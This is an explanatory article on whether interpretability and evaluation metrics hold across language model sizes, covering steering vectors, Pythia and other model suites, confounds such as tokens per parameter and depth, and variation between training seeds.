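# Consistency of interpretability and evaluation metrics across model sizes

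## What it means for a metric to hold across model sizes

Evaluation metrics score what a language model does, such as the share of exam questions it answers correctly, while interpretability metrics score what goes on inside it, such as how well a written explanation of one internal component fits that component's activity. Language models range from a few million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to hundreds of billions or more, and a metric that supports a conclusion about a small model may not support it for a large one. When that happens, either the models differ or the measurement is faulty.

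Studies of steering vectors have found opposite trends with model size. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's internal activity to change its behaviour. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (Ali, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that steering weakened as size grew across three of Meta's Llama 2 chat models, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) tested five Pythia models, from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and found that the average effect was more than three times as large in the largest model as in the smallest.

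Both results could be right. Ali and colleagues measured how often a model chose to refuse a harmful request, while Billa measured the probability of a particular next word in short factual prompts. The model sizes also barely overlap, since the largest Pythia model in the comparison is about as big as the smallest Llama 2. The two headline results can't show whether steering gets stronger and then weaker with size, whether the trend depends on the behaviour or the model family, or whether the two metrics respond differently to size.

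### The parts of a language model

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Its parameters, or weights, determine its predictions, and training adjusts them over a large body of text. Model size is the number of parameters. "Scale" is a looser word that can also cover the number of training tokens and the computation used in training. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) studied Pythia models of different sizes, each trained on about 300 billion tokens.

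Nearly all current language models are transformers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a review of interpretability research up to mid-2026, describes a transformer as a stack of layers that read from and write to a shared channel called the residual stream. At each position in the text, the stream holds a list of numbers. The length of that list is the model's width, and the number of layers is its depth.

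Each layer works in two steps. First its attention heads move information between positions: a head gives a weight to the current token and each earlier one, with the weights adding up to one, and brings over a mixture in those proportions. Then a small network, the MLP, transforms the list at each position separately. Both steps add their result to what is already in the stream. If $h_\ell$ is the stream after layer $\ell$, and one leaves out some rescaling,

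$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

A model's activations are the numbers it computes as it processes a text. They change with every input, unlike its parameters, which stay fixed once training ends.

Designers can make a model bigger by adding layers, widening them, or both. *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) compares 11 models, including Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers, and Llama-3.1-70B, which has 80. But Qwen2.5-7B has the same 28 layers as Qwen2.5-1.5B, and its extra parameters are in wider layers. Comparing a small model with a large one can therefore involve a difference in depth in one model family but not in another.

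Measuring a model's behaviour requires only its outputs, while measuring its internals requires its activations or weights. Barez and colleagues repeat the usual argument for the extra effort, which is that two models can give identical outputs through very different computations, one robust and the other a brittle shortcut.

Changes in model size cause different problems for interpretability metrics and evaluation metrics. Evaluation metrics measure behaviour, which has the same form at every size: an answer is right or wrong whether the model that wrote it has 160 million parameters or 12 billion. But a small model may score at the floor, where it does no better than guessing, or a large one at the ceiling, where it gets everything right. Near either end, real differences don't show up in the scores.

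Models of different sizes have internals that differ in form. A list of 2,304 numbers can't be subtracted from one twice as long, and a model with 16 layers has no layer 40. Matching parts by label doesn't help much either. Trott points out that a head's place within its layer is arbitrary, so there is no reason to expect the first head of layer 3 to do the same job in two models, even two with the same design and training data. Any internal metric that spans sizes therefore depends on a choice of which parts to compare, such as the layer halfway up each model or the best-matching head in each, and a different choice can give a different score.

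### Value, order and trend

"The metric is consistent" can mean three things. Suppose a researcher scores three methods on three sizes of model, with these invented results:

| Method | 160 million | 1.4 billion | 12 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| B | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.58 |

Value consistency means that the metric gives the same number at every size, and here it fails in every row. Order consistency means that the metric ranks the methods the same way at every size, and here it holds because A is always ahead of B and B is always ahead of C. Trend consistency means that, as size grows, the scores of all methods move in the same direction, and it also holds because every row rises.

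Order and trend can change independently. If method B had scored 0.85 at 12 billion parameters, the scores in every row would still rise with model size, but B would have overtaken A. If method C had gone from 0.41 to 0.52 and back to 0.47, the order of the methods would be the same, but C's scores would no longer rise at every step.

How much consistency a researcher needs depends on how they use the metric. Someone who picks the best method on a small model to use on a large one needs only the order of the methods to stay the same. Someone who sets a pass mark needs the scores themselves to stay similar. With a pass mark of 0.5, for example, method C fails at 160 million parameters and passes at 12 billion. A forecast for a model larger than any yet tested depends on the trend in scores as size increases. Claims about margins also require more than a stable order, because A leads B by 0.07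 on the smallest model and by 0.13 on the largest.

Real comparisons involve more items than three and rarely agree perfectly, so researchers put a number on the agreement between two orderings. The usual choice is Spearman's rank correlation. Rank the $n$ items at each of two sizes, let $d_i$ be the difference between the two ranks of item $i$, and, if there are no ties,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

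The result is 1 when the orders match, −1 when one reverses the other, and around 0 when they are unrelated. If items tie, each takes the average of the ranks they share, and $\rho$ is the ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks. When B overtakes A, two methods each move by one place, so the squared differences add up to 2 and $\rho$ is 1 − 12/24, or 0.5. With only three methods, even a perfect score is weak evidence, since two random orders match one time in six.

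Billa gives a real case with more items. Billa proposes a diagnostic for steering that takes little compute. It applies a model's own output step to a middle layer and counts how often the right answer already comes out. The diagnostic ranked concepts on a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters in much the same order as steering success did on a Llama model with 8 billion ($\rho$ = 0.85). This is useful for screening concepts with little compute, but it doesn't predict how strong the effect on the larger model will be, because Spearman's formula uses only ranks and treats a lead of 0.01 like a lead of 0.3.

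### When a changing score is a fault

A metric can hold across model sizes even if its values change, because the models themselves may differ in the property it measures. If that property grows with size, getting the same value at every size would be a reason to doubt the metric.

Trott studied attention heads that attend to the immediately preceding token, scoring each head by the average share of its attention that goes there. The study covered four Pythia sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine training seeds each (a training seed is the random number that fixes a model's starting weights and the order of its data). At every size, these heads appeared after roughly 2 billion training tokens. In the larger models they appeared somewhat earlier, strengthened faster and reached a higher peak. These differences held across the seeds, so they look real and are unlikely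 to be due to a lucky starting point.

Even so, the higher peak may come partly from the number of heads. Trott's curves follow the highest-scoring head in each model, and the larger Pythia models have more heads, so their highest score would tend to be higher even if all heads' scores came from the same distribution. Averaging over all heads would avoid this, but heads with other functions would dilute the average.

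Noise is a more common problem. A researcher with one model per size has only one random sample at each size. A difference between sizes is not evidence of an effect of size if it is no larger than the difference between two models of the same size trained with different seeds.

A metric can also reflect something that is only correlated with size. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) examined circuits, the small parts of a model that reproduce its behaviour on one task, covering three types of circuit in six models. In the models with grouped-query attention, which saves computation by having several attention heads share some components, circuits were concentrated in one or two heads. In models of comparable size with ordinary attention, circuits were diffuse and harder to disrupt cleanly. Attention design predicted the shape of a circuit better than parameter count did. Six models is a small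 sample for separating the effects of design and size, but a researcher who compared a small model with ordinary attention to a large one with grouped-query attention could mistake an effect of design for an effect of size.

A metric may work better at some model sizes than at others. Billa's diagnostic predicted steering success only loosely on the 160-million-parameter Pythia model ($\rho$ = 0.42) but closely on the 6.9-billion-parameter one ($\rho$ = 0.86). A likely reason is a floor effect. Steering worked for only 5 of 23 concepts on the smallest model, against 9 on the largest, and when most effects are close to zero, their ranks are mostly noise.

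### Why small models stand in for large ones

Whether a metric holds across model sizes matters mainly because researchers mostly cannot run every measurement on the models that people use. They need the weights to read or alter activations, and the developers of many leading models keep those private. *Modelpedia* (2026), a catalogue of published findings about AI models, contains almost none based on interventions in closed models. Most of its findings from ICLR 2025, a large machine-learning conference, are based on a single model and a single dataset.

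According to Barez and colleagues, training one current circuit-tracing tool for a model with 9 billion parameters can take thousands of GPU hours. Partly for this reason, the field relies on small models such as GPT-2 Small, which has 117 million parameters. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, includes GPT-2 Small alongside three larger models but cautions that GPT-2 Small may rely on qualitatively different mechanisms. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) says it "remains uncertain" whether techniques from smaller models transfer to the most advanced systems.

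Developers depend on small models for a different reason. A full-size training run is too expensive to repeat, so they train small models on the candidate datasets and settings and use the results to choose what goes into the large one. This works well for loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token. In *Position*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) call predicting loss routine, thanks to scaling laws, which are formulas that relate loss to size, data and computation. They consider the prediction of capabilities, biases and safety-relevant behaviour unsolved.

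Researchers still disagree about how far findings about model internals carry over between models. Barez and colleagues distinguish weak universality, the hypothesis that different models arrive at the same algorithms but may encode them differently, from strong universality, the hypothesis that the encodings also converge. Their review finds support for the weak version in attention patterns, features and circuits that recur across models and scales. It finds less support for the strong version, whose evidence relies on similarity scores that recent studies have shown to be fragile. If only the weak version is true, a detailed finding about one model may not extend beyond that model's family and task.

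Whether a metric holds may also depend on which layers it measures. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared activations across models and found high similarity in the layers before a model's answer stabilizes (0.875 on a common index) and low similarity after that point (0.274). This suggests that findings about how models process input should transfer between models better than findings about late-stage reasoning.

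The most encouraging results come from Armstrong and colleagues, who transferred the direction that controls refusal from one model to another through a learned linear map between their activations. They tested models from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. With a map learned from ordinary questions, the transferred direction had on average 54% of the effect of the target model's own. Adding 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts to the map's training data raised this to 102%, which showed that the shortfall had come from the map. The gap in size made no difference, and a direction from the 1-billion-parameter Llama had 101% of the effect of the 70-billion-parameter model's own. These results cover only directions and simple probes, though, and circuits are more intricate to transfer.

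The field has no standard test for whether a metric holds across model sizes. Barez and colleagues propose five dimensions for judging an interpretability method. The closest to this question is stability, meaning robustness to things that should not affect the result. They list random seeds, hyperparameters (the settings a researcher chooses) and paraphrases of the input, but not model size, which would fit badly because it often should affect the result. Their formula for sensitivity to hyperparameters subtracts the lowest score from the highest and divides by the mean. Applied across the three sizes in the table above, it gives method A a sensitivity of 0.29, but the figure would be the same whether A's score rose because of the models or because of a flaw in the metric.

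## Choosing the models: what open suites hold fixed

To attribute a difference in scores to size, a researcher needs models that differ in size and as little else as possible. Most model families don't meet this standard because their developers changed the data or training settings between models. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of memorization research, which had relied on the GPT-Neo family even though those models were trained on slightly different datasets in different orders. A trend with size in that family could equally be due to these differences in data.

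Pythia is a model suite, a set of models of several sizes that share a training recipe and are open for study. It removes many of the differences other than size that could affect a comparison between models, but some remain, including a few that no suite could remove.

### What Pythia holds fixed

Pythia has eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. All the models were trained on the same text in the same order, from the Pile, a public collection of English documents. Every training step uses 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or about 2.1 million tokens, and every run lasts 143,000 steps, or about 300 billion tokens. By step 40,000, models of every size have therefore trained on the same 84 billion tokens.

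Each run comes with 154 checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. One was saved before the first step, ten at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and the rest at every thousandth step. The release also includes a tool that rebuilds the exact training batches, so a researcher can look up which data a model had been trained on by any checkpoint.

Where consistency was likely to cost performance, Biderman and colleagues chose consistency. Small models usually train on small batches, but the Pythia models below 1 billion parameters use batches four to eight times the usual size, to match the larger ones. Every model also runs its attention heads and its MLP side by side on the same input, instead of one after the other:

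$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}).$$

Developers generally avoided this design in models with fewer than 6 billion parameters, but the Pythia models did about as well on standard benchmarks as Meta's OPT models of the same size.

In the first version of the suite, training settings differed between models. Three models used batches twice as large as the others. The learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights, fell to zero by the end of training in the two largest models but only to a tenth of its peak in the rest. The team retrained the whole suite to remove these differences and replaced the public files in March 2023. The team's own findings still held after retraining, but a paper from early 2023 may describe models that differ from the current ones.

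The suite also has a second copy, trained on the Pile with near-duplicate documents removed. That leaves 207 billion tokens, so training passes over the data about one and a half times. If a trend with size appears in both copies, it probably doesn't depend on repeated documents. The copies aren't always interchangeable, though. Biderman and colleagues saw no clear benefit from deduplication, but *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) used the standard copy because the deduplicated models did worse on its task in early tests.

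### What still changes with size

The settings below come from Biderman and colleagues, except the last column, which is 300 billion tokens divided by the size in each model's name.

| Model | Layers | Width | Heads | Peak learning rate | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 6 | 512 | 8 | 10.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 4,300 |
| 160M | 12 | 768 | 12 | 6.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 1,900 |
| 410M | 24 | 1,024 | 16 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 730 |
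| 1.0B | 16 | 2,048 | 8 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 300 |
| 1.4B | 24 | 2,048 | 16 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 210 |
| 2.8B | 32 | 2,560 | 32 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 110 |
| 6.9B | 32 | 4,096 | 32 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 43 |
| 12B | 36 | 5,120 | 40 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 25 |

The sizes in the first column depend on whether embeddings, the tables that turn tokens into vectors and back, are counted. Embeddings hold nearly three-quarters of the smallest model's parameters, and only 18.9 million are in its layers. Biderman and colleagues recommend the count without embeddings for most analyses. By that count, the largest model is about 600 times the size of the smallest, compared with about 170 times by name. The 160M model is 4.5 times the size of the 70M model, rather than 2.3 times, so an apparent jump between the two may partly reflect this larger difference in size.

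**Tokens per parameter.** When model size varies, the number of training tokens and the number of tokens per parameter can't both stay fixed. Pythia fixes the number of tokens. Its largest model gets 25 per parameter, close to the 20 that the 2022 Chinchilla study recommended as the best use of a fixed amount of computation. Its smallest gets more than 200 times the recommended number.

Long training seems to harm the small models. Wang, Tang and Qi (2026), in *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics*, smoothed the public loss curves and found that the 70M model reached its lowest training loss at about step 50,000 and the 160M model at about step 76,000, while the 410M model was still improving near the end. If a metric tracks the small models' decline, comparing final checkpoints will make it appear to improve with size, partly because of the length of training.

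Earlier checkpoints give a partial check, since a trend that appears at both step 50,000 and step 143,000 is unlikely to come only from the late decline. Matching tokens per parameter is harder. The 1.0B model reaches 25 tokens per parameter at about step 12,000, but the 70M model reaches that ratio at about step 830, and Wang and colleagues note that the learning rate warms up until step 1,430. Both models would also be partway through training, with a learning rate far from its final value, while the 12B model has finished.

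Other suites fix the ratio instead. Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, show that this has its own cost. A common formula for the loss of a model with $N$ parameters and $D$ training tokens is

$$L(N,D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E,$$

where the first term is the loss due to limited size, the second the loss due to limited data, and $E$ the part that neither can remove. With $k$ tokens per parameter, $D = kN$, and the formula becomes

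$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{k^{\beta}N^{\beta}} + E.$$

The Chinchilla study estimated $\alpha$ at about 0.34 and $\beta$ at about 0.28. These values are so close that, when $D$ grows in proportion to $N$, both terms shrink at nearly the same rate and the runs can determine only their sum. When $D$ is fixed, as in Pythia, the data term is a constant that merges with $E$. Comparing the finished models then measures the effect of size at 300 billion training tokens, but not the effect of data. Neither design alone can determine how much of an improvement comes from size and how much from data.

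Kricheli and colleagues tested this on models of 5 to 77 million parameters. They fitted formulas to two sets of runs, one with 12 fixed ratios between 1 and 5 tokens per parameter and one that crossed model sizes with dataset sizes in a grid. On runs left out of the fit, the formulas fitted to the grid predicted better in 97.3% of comparisons. In ten public releases from other researchers, some with much larger models, grid-like selections of runs gave better predictions only about half the time, so the practical benefit at larger sizes is still uncertain. The experiments measured only loss, but the underlying problem should affect any metric that depends on both model size and dataset size.

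For new experiments, they recommend training at two widely separated ratios, such as 20 and 400 tokens per parameter, with half the runs at each. The computation required grows quickly. *Fault-tolerant foundation models* (2026) used ratios of 10, 20, 80 and 320 for models up to 110 million parameters but stopped at 20 for its six larger ones, because the omitted runs would have needed ten times as much computation as all the others combined.

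**Learning rate.** The peak learning rate in Pythia falls by a factor of eight from the smallest model to the largest. A rate that suits one size may suit another badly, and the effects of poor tuning can look like effects of size. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) instead used a single rate for its own models, which have Pythia's names and range from 70M to 1B. At 70M, that rate was less than a third of Pythia's. Neither choice is neutral, since a single rate keeps the number the same across sizes, while varying the rate tries to keep the quality of the tuning the same.

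Small differences in learning rate may matter for some metrics. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) retrained Pythia-160M with the original seed on a newer version of the training code. The new code kept the learning rate higher through the second half of training, which raised its total over the whole run by about 6%. Over the course of training, the new model improved much less than the original on a test of subliminal learning, in which one model picks up another's traits from seemingly unrelated data. Other changes in the software may have contributed, so anyone adding a model size to a suite should use the same version of the code as well as the same settings.

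**Depth and width.** As the models get larger, depth rises from 6 layers to 24, drops to 16 at 1.0B and then rises to 36. A metric that depends on depth will therefore have a kink at 1.0B that is unrelated to parameter count. The size of each attention head (width divided by number of heads) is even less regular: 64 in the three smallest models, 256 at 1.0B, 128 at 1.4B and 80 at 2.8B. This could affect any metric that scores heads individually.

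Shape can have a large effect on loss. *The Depth Delusion* (2026) compared two models with about 7 billion parameters. The model with 32 wide layers had a loss of 2.298, and the one with 64 narrower layers had a loss of 2.417. This gap is more than half the improvement from 3 billion to 7 billion parameters in the same experiments, using the better shape at each size. These were single runs with extreme shapes, and Pythia's shapes vary less.

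One solution is to compare only models of the same depth. *Mechanisms of Width Scaling in Normalized Residual Networks* (2026) did this with Pythia's 2.8B and 6.9B models, which both have 32 layers, and with the 70M model and two smaller ones added to the suite later, all with 6 layers. The 410M and 1.4B models also match, with 24 layers each. The closest Pythia comes to a comparison in which only depth varies is between the 1.0B and 1.4B models, which have the same width.

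Wang and colleagues leave the 1.0B model out of their comparisons. They cite its depth, a defect in one of its released checkpoints, and the fact that it is the only model in the suite trained in a different number format, after a sudden rise in loss. Leaving it out widens the gap between model sizes in the middle of the suite.

### A worked case: term frequency

Biderman and colleagues used the suite to test whether a model answers questions more accurately when the terms in them appeared more often in its training data. In one test, the models answered questions such as "What is 24 times 7?" given zero, four or sixteen solved examples. For each value of the first number, from 0 to 99, the researchers compared average accuracy with how often that number had appeared in the training data up to the checkpoint being tested. They also tested trivia questions and counted how often the relevant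 names appeared.

They report a sharp change after 65,000 steps, 45% of the way through training. From then on, models with at least 2.8 billion parameters did better on frequent terms, and smaller models mostly did not. The multiplication results show the gap in accuracy between the most frequent tenth of numbers and the least frequent tenth, in percentage points:

| Step | Solved examples | 160M | 1.0B | 2.8B | 12B |
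|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13,000 | 4 | 2.8 | 7.8 | 12.6 | 13.2 |
| 39,000 | 4 | 7.0 | 11.8 | 33.6 | 29.0 |
| 65,000 | 4 | 4.0 | 12.8 | 34.4 | 47.0 |
| 91,000 | 4 | 11.2 | 11.0 | 46.4 | 58.0 |
| 117,000 | 4 | 4.0 | 11.0 | 66.6 | 72.4 |
| 143,000 | 4 | 8.6 | 12.8 | 66.0 | 75.6 |
| 143,000 | 0 | 12.2 | 15.2 | 4.0 | 42.2 |

Because the models share a data order, at any step they have all been trained on each number equally often, so differences in training data can't explain the difference between the 1.0B and 2.8B models. Undertraining of the small models can't explain it either, because they had more tokens per parameter than the large ones throughout.

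The evidence for the thresholds is weaker. On multiplication, the gap at 2.8B had reached 33.6 points by step 39,000, well before the reported change. When the prompt has no solved examples, the final gap at 2.8B is only 4.0 points, smaller than at 1.0B, so the size at which the effect appears depends on the prompt.

A floor effect may also hide the link in small models. The gap is the difference between two accuracies, so it can't exceed the higher one. Models below 1 billion parameters rarely solved even the addition problems, so they could show little or no gap however strongly frequency affects them. The probability a model assigns to the right answer would be a better measure, because it can change while accuracy stays near zero.

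Two details of the suite add further doubt. The jump from 1.0B to 2.8B doubles the number of layers, from 16 to 32. This experiment also used the deduplicated copy, whose models start their second pass through the data at about step 99,000. The gap at 2.8B grew by 20 points between steps 91,000 and 117,000, so repetition may have contributed. Running the experiment on the standard copy would be a useful check, since its models never finish a first pass.

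The finding still supports a strong link between frequency and accuracy in the larger models when the prompt includes solved examples, but it is much weaker evidence that the link begins at 2.8 billion parameters.

### What other suites add

Pythia has only one training run per size. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci et al., 2025) adds nine training seeds at each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters, with the same 154 checkpoints per run. Each new seed changes both the starting weights and how documents are grouped into batches. The extra runs stop at 410 million parameters because of cost, so they measure chance variation only at the small end of the suite.

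*DataDecide*, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), also varies the training data. Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained models on 25 datasets at 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three seeds each, for a total of 1,050 models. They wanted to learn whether small models can identify the best dataset for a larger one. Researchers studying metrics can use the suite to test whether a trend with size holds across datasets. Every model trains on 100 tokens per parameter, so the amount of training data always grows with model size. Except at 1 billion parameters, the second and third seeds stop after a quarter of the planned computation, which makes their final scores hard to compare with the first seed's.

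*open-sci-ref-0.02* (Nezhurina, Raj and colleagues, 2026) trains models of four sizes, from 0.13 to 1.7 billion parameters, on nine datasets. All four sizes have 22 or 24 layers, so nearly all the growth is in width. The learning rate stays constant after warm-up and falls only in the last fifth of training, which makes mid-run checkpoints easier to compare than Pythia's. Some 1.7B runs continue to 1 trillion tokens, so researchers can vary the amount of data while holding size fixed.

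But the team tuned its recipe at 1.3 billion parameters and applied it unchanged to every size, so the smallest models may perform worse than they could. Nezhurina and colleagues themselves warn that a weak small model makes a trend look too steep. They cite EuroLLM-1.7B, which scored below one of their own 1.7B models despite using 13 times as much training computation.

Larger open models come in fewer sizes. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists Ai2's OLMo 2 in 1B, 7B, 13B and 32B versions, and Olmo 3 in 7B and 32B. Ai2 (2025) released the full 5.9-trillion-token dataset used to train Olmo 3. The dates in the OLMo 2 file names run from November 2024 to April 2025, so a researcher should compare the training recipes before treating the four sizes as a controlled series.

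Two other releases from 2026 extend the range in opposite directions. Kricheli and colleagues published the checkpoints of about 1,900 models, none larger than 77 million parameters. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) offers models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, along with intermediate checkpoints, training code and data preparation tools. Comparing only two sizes can reveal a difference but not the shape of a trend. The finished Apertus models also differ in more than size, because the 70B model skipped one of the later training stages.

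### How open a model must be

How open a model must be depends on what the study claims. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) argues that closed models, which return only text, can prove that some system can do a task but are unsuitable for most comparisons. A provider can change a closed model without changing its name, and hidden instructions or filters may affect its answers. On a test that asked whether numbers were prime, the scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 shifted by as much as 60% over three months in 2023.

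Downloadable weights solve both problems, and they are enough for many measurements of a model's internals. Explaining why models differ may also require the training data and checkpoints, and models trained from several seeds make the explanation stronger. For example, weights are enough to show that two sizes in a family score differently, but a researcher who wants to show that size caused the difference also needs to know that the models were otherwise alike.

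Commercial open-weight families usually fail this last requirement. Alibaba's Qwen3 has six standard sizes from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and Google's Gemma 3 has four from 1 to 27 billion, but neither company has released the training data. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026) estimates the effect of size within families on the grounds that the data mixture stays fixed, but nobody outside the company can check this when the data is undisclosed.

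Qwen3 appears to have the familiar confound between model size and training tokens per parameter. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) reports that all sizes were trained on 36 trillion tokens, which is 60,000 per parameter for the smallest model and about 1,100 for the largest, the 32B. No version of the 32B from before the final training stages is public, so a comparison that includes it has to use the finished versions.

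Mixing generations of a model family adds another confound to comparisons across sizes. *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (2026) found that, at similar model sizes, the largest activation values rose from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 and then fell in Qwen3.5. If a researcher filled in a missing size in one generation with a model from another, the difference between generations could look like an effect of size.

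| Release | Sizes | Released seeds per size | Checkpoints | Training data | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 8, in two copies | 1 | 154 per run | Public, with exact order | 12B |
| PolyPythias | 5 | 10, with the originals | 154 per run | Public, with exact order | 410M |
| DataDecide | 14 | 3, all complete only at 1B | Over 30,000 in total | Public, 25 datasets | 1B |
| open-sci-ref-0.02 | 4 | 1 | Yes | Public, 9 datasets | 1.7B |
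| Kricheli and colleagues | 14 | 1 | Yes | Public, 5 datasets | 77M |
| OLMo 2 | 4 | 1 | Yes | Public | 32B |
| Olmo 3 | 2 | 1 | Yes | Public | 32B |
| Apertus 1.5 | 2 | 1 | Yes | Documented, with preparation tools | 70B |
| Qwen3 (standard models) | 6 | 1 | Final versions only | Undisclosed | 32B |
| Gemma 3 | 4 | 1 | Final versions only | Undisclosed | 27B |

Some sizes in a suite may be unusable for a given task. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) dropped every Pythia model below 410 million parameters because they performed poorly. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, the 70M model got between 30% and 67% of answers right, while the four larger models all scored at least 92.9%. A researcher should first run the task on every size, then choose models that show neither floor nor ceiling effects.

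### The distance to the largest models

Developers of the most capable closed models rarely publish parameter counts, so the largest open-weight models are the closest available guide to their size. *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) lists Ant Group's Ling 2.5, which has a trillion parameters, among the releases of early 2026. It is about 80 times the size of the largest Pythia model, 1,000 times the largest in DataDecide and 2,400 times the largest in PolyPythias. The difference in computation per token is smaller, because many very large models use only a fraction of their parameters on each token.

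The gap in training is wide even for models that fit on a few GPUs. A standard estimate of training computation is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. By that estimate, Qwen3-32B took about 320 times as much computation as Pythia-12B, although it has fewer than three times as many parameters. Apertus narrows the gap in size with a model of 70 billion parameters, and its first version was trained on 15 trillion tokens of text. However, it comes in only two sizes, with one training run for each.

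## Measuring variation that has nothing to do with size

A difference in scores between two model sizes is evidence that size affects the score only if it exceeds the variation in scores at a single size. That variation comes from the training seed, the choice of test items, the sampling settings and the wording of the prompt.

More testing reduces some of this variation but not all of it. Suppose a researcher trains $R$ models at each of two sizes and tests each model on the same $N$ items, with $K$ answers per item. If $\bar A$ and $\bar B$ are the average scores at the two sizes, then roughly

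$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar A-\bar B) \approx \frac{\tau_A^2+\tau_B^2}{R} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{items}}^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{answers}}^2}{RNK}.$$

Here $\tau$ is the standard deviation between training runs at one size. The second term is needed because the gap between the sizes varies from item to item, and the third because a model can answer the same item differently each time. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) and *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) derive the last two terms for a comparison of two fixed models.

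Adding items shrinks those two terms but not the first, because a training seed can shift a model's answers to many items together. In most comparisons across sizes $R$ is 1, and more testing can't compensate for that. Prompt wording has no term because most studies give every model the same prompt. If that prompt suits one size better than another, it biases the gap, and repeating the test doesn't remove the bias.

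### Training seed

PolyPythias has ten training seeds at each of five model sizes, which allows a direct estimate of $\tau$. Van der Wal and colleagues tested its models on eight multiple-choice benchmarks. Models of every size scored near chance on four of them, so the seed could have little effect on accuracy there. On the other four, larger models scored higher and accuracy varied little between seeds, apart from two runs at 410 million parameters.

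The individual answers were much less stable than the accuracy. To measure agreement between seeds, van der Wal and colleagues used Cohen's kappa, which allows for the agreement that would occur by chance. If two models give the same answer to a share $p_o$ of the questions, and would do so on a share $p_e$ by chance, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Agreement with the original run peaked at about 0.7 around training step 1,000, possibly because all the models first converge on the same wrong answers. It fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there. On a test with four options that the models choose equally often, $p_e$ is 0.25, so a kappa of 0.5 means that two seeds give the same answer to 62.5% of the questions and different answers to the rest, even if their accuracy is identical.

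This matters for any study that follows individual questions across sizes. Even if size has no effect, a large model will get many questions right that a small one gets wrong, so the study should compare the list of those questions with the equivalent list for two models of the same size trained with different seeds.

Van der Wal and colleagues classed a run as unusual if its accuracy was more than two standard deviations from the mean for that size and task. Only seeds 3 and 4 at 410 million parameters qualified, and only those two runs had sudden spikes in training loss. The rule is lenient because bad runs inflate the standard deviation used to judge them. If two runs out of ten were equally bad and the other eight were identical, the bad ones would be exactly two standard deviations from the mean, so the rule would miss them.

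Instability may be more common in larger models. If two bad runs fell at random among the 50, both would be at the largest size tested only about 4% of the time. But this is one small sample, and the larger Pythia models have a single run each, so nobody can check whether those runs are typical. The original 410M run is not one of the outliers.

Statistics of the weights may help identify a bad run when there are no others to compare it with. Van der Wal and colleagues fitted a model that sorts checkpoints into five states, using measures such as the average size of the weights. The two outlier runs departed from the usual sequence of states long before their accuracy fell. Versions fitted to the 31M, 70M or 160M models also identified these runs, but the version fitted to the 14M models did not. Reliable prediction required at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps, so the method is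 better for checking a finished run than for stopping a bad one early.

Scores on three tests of gender, covering grammatical agreement and stereotypes, varied widely between seeds. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that the models' actual bias varies less than the scores suggest, and that the tests are unreliable because they have too few items or poor ones. The experiment can't confirm this, since each seed also changes how documents are grouped into batches, which could produce real differences. A longer test would help settle it by reducing the noise from individual items while preserving real differences between runs. Either way, a trend in these scores based on one run per size would be unreliable.

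The study also trained probes, small classifiers that predict a property from a model's activations, on seven language tasks such as identifying parts of speech. It tracked how well the probes classified words, how compactly they encoded the labels, and how far they shifted between checkpoints throughout training. The training curves were very similar across model sizes, with average correlations of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.94 for the three measures.

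These figures partly reflect how the researchers calculated them. They joined the values for all tasks and checkpoints into one long series per size, so two sizes correlate strongly if both find the same tasks easy and both improve after step 1,000. Two sizes can also correlate strongly when their values differ. The probes did better on larger models, and on tasks about meaning, such as recognizing names, larger models encoded the labels more compactly by 5 to 10 percentage points. The results support the view that different sizes follow similar trends during training, but they don't show that a probe score from a 14M model can stand in for one from a 410M model.

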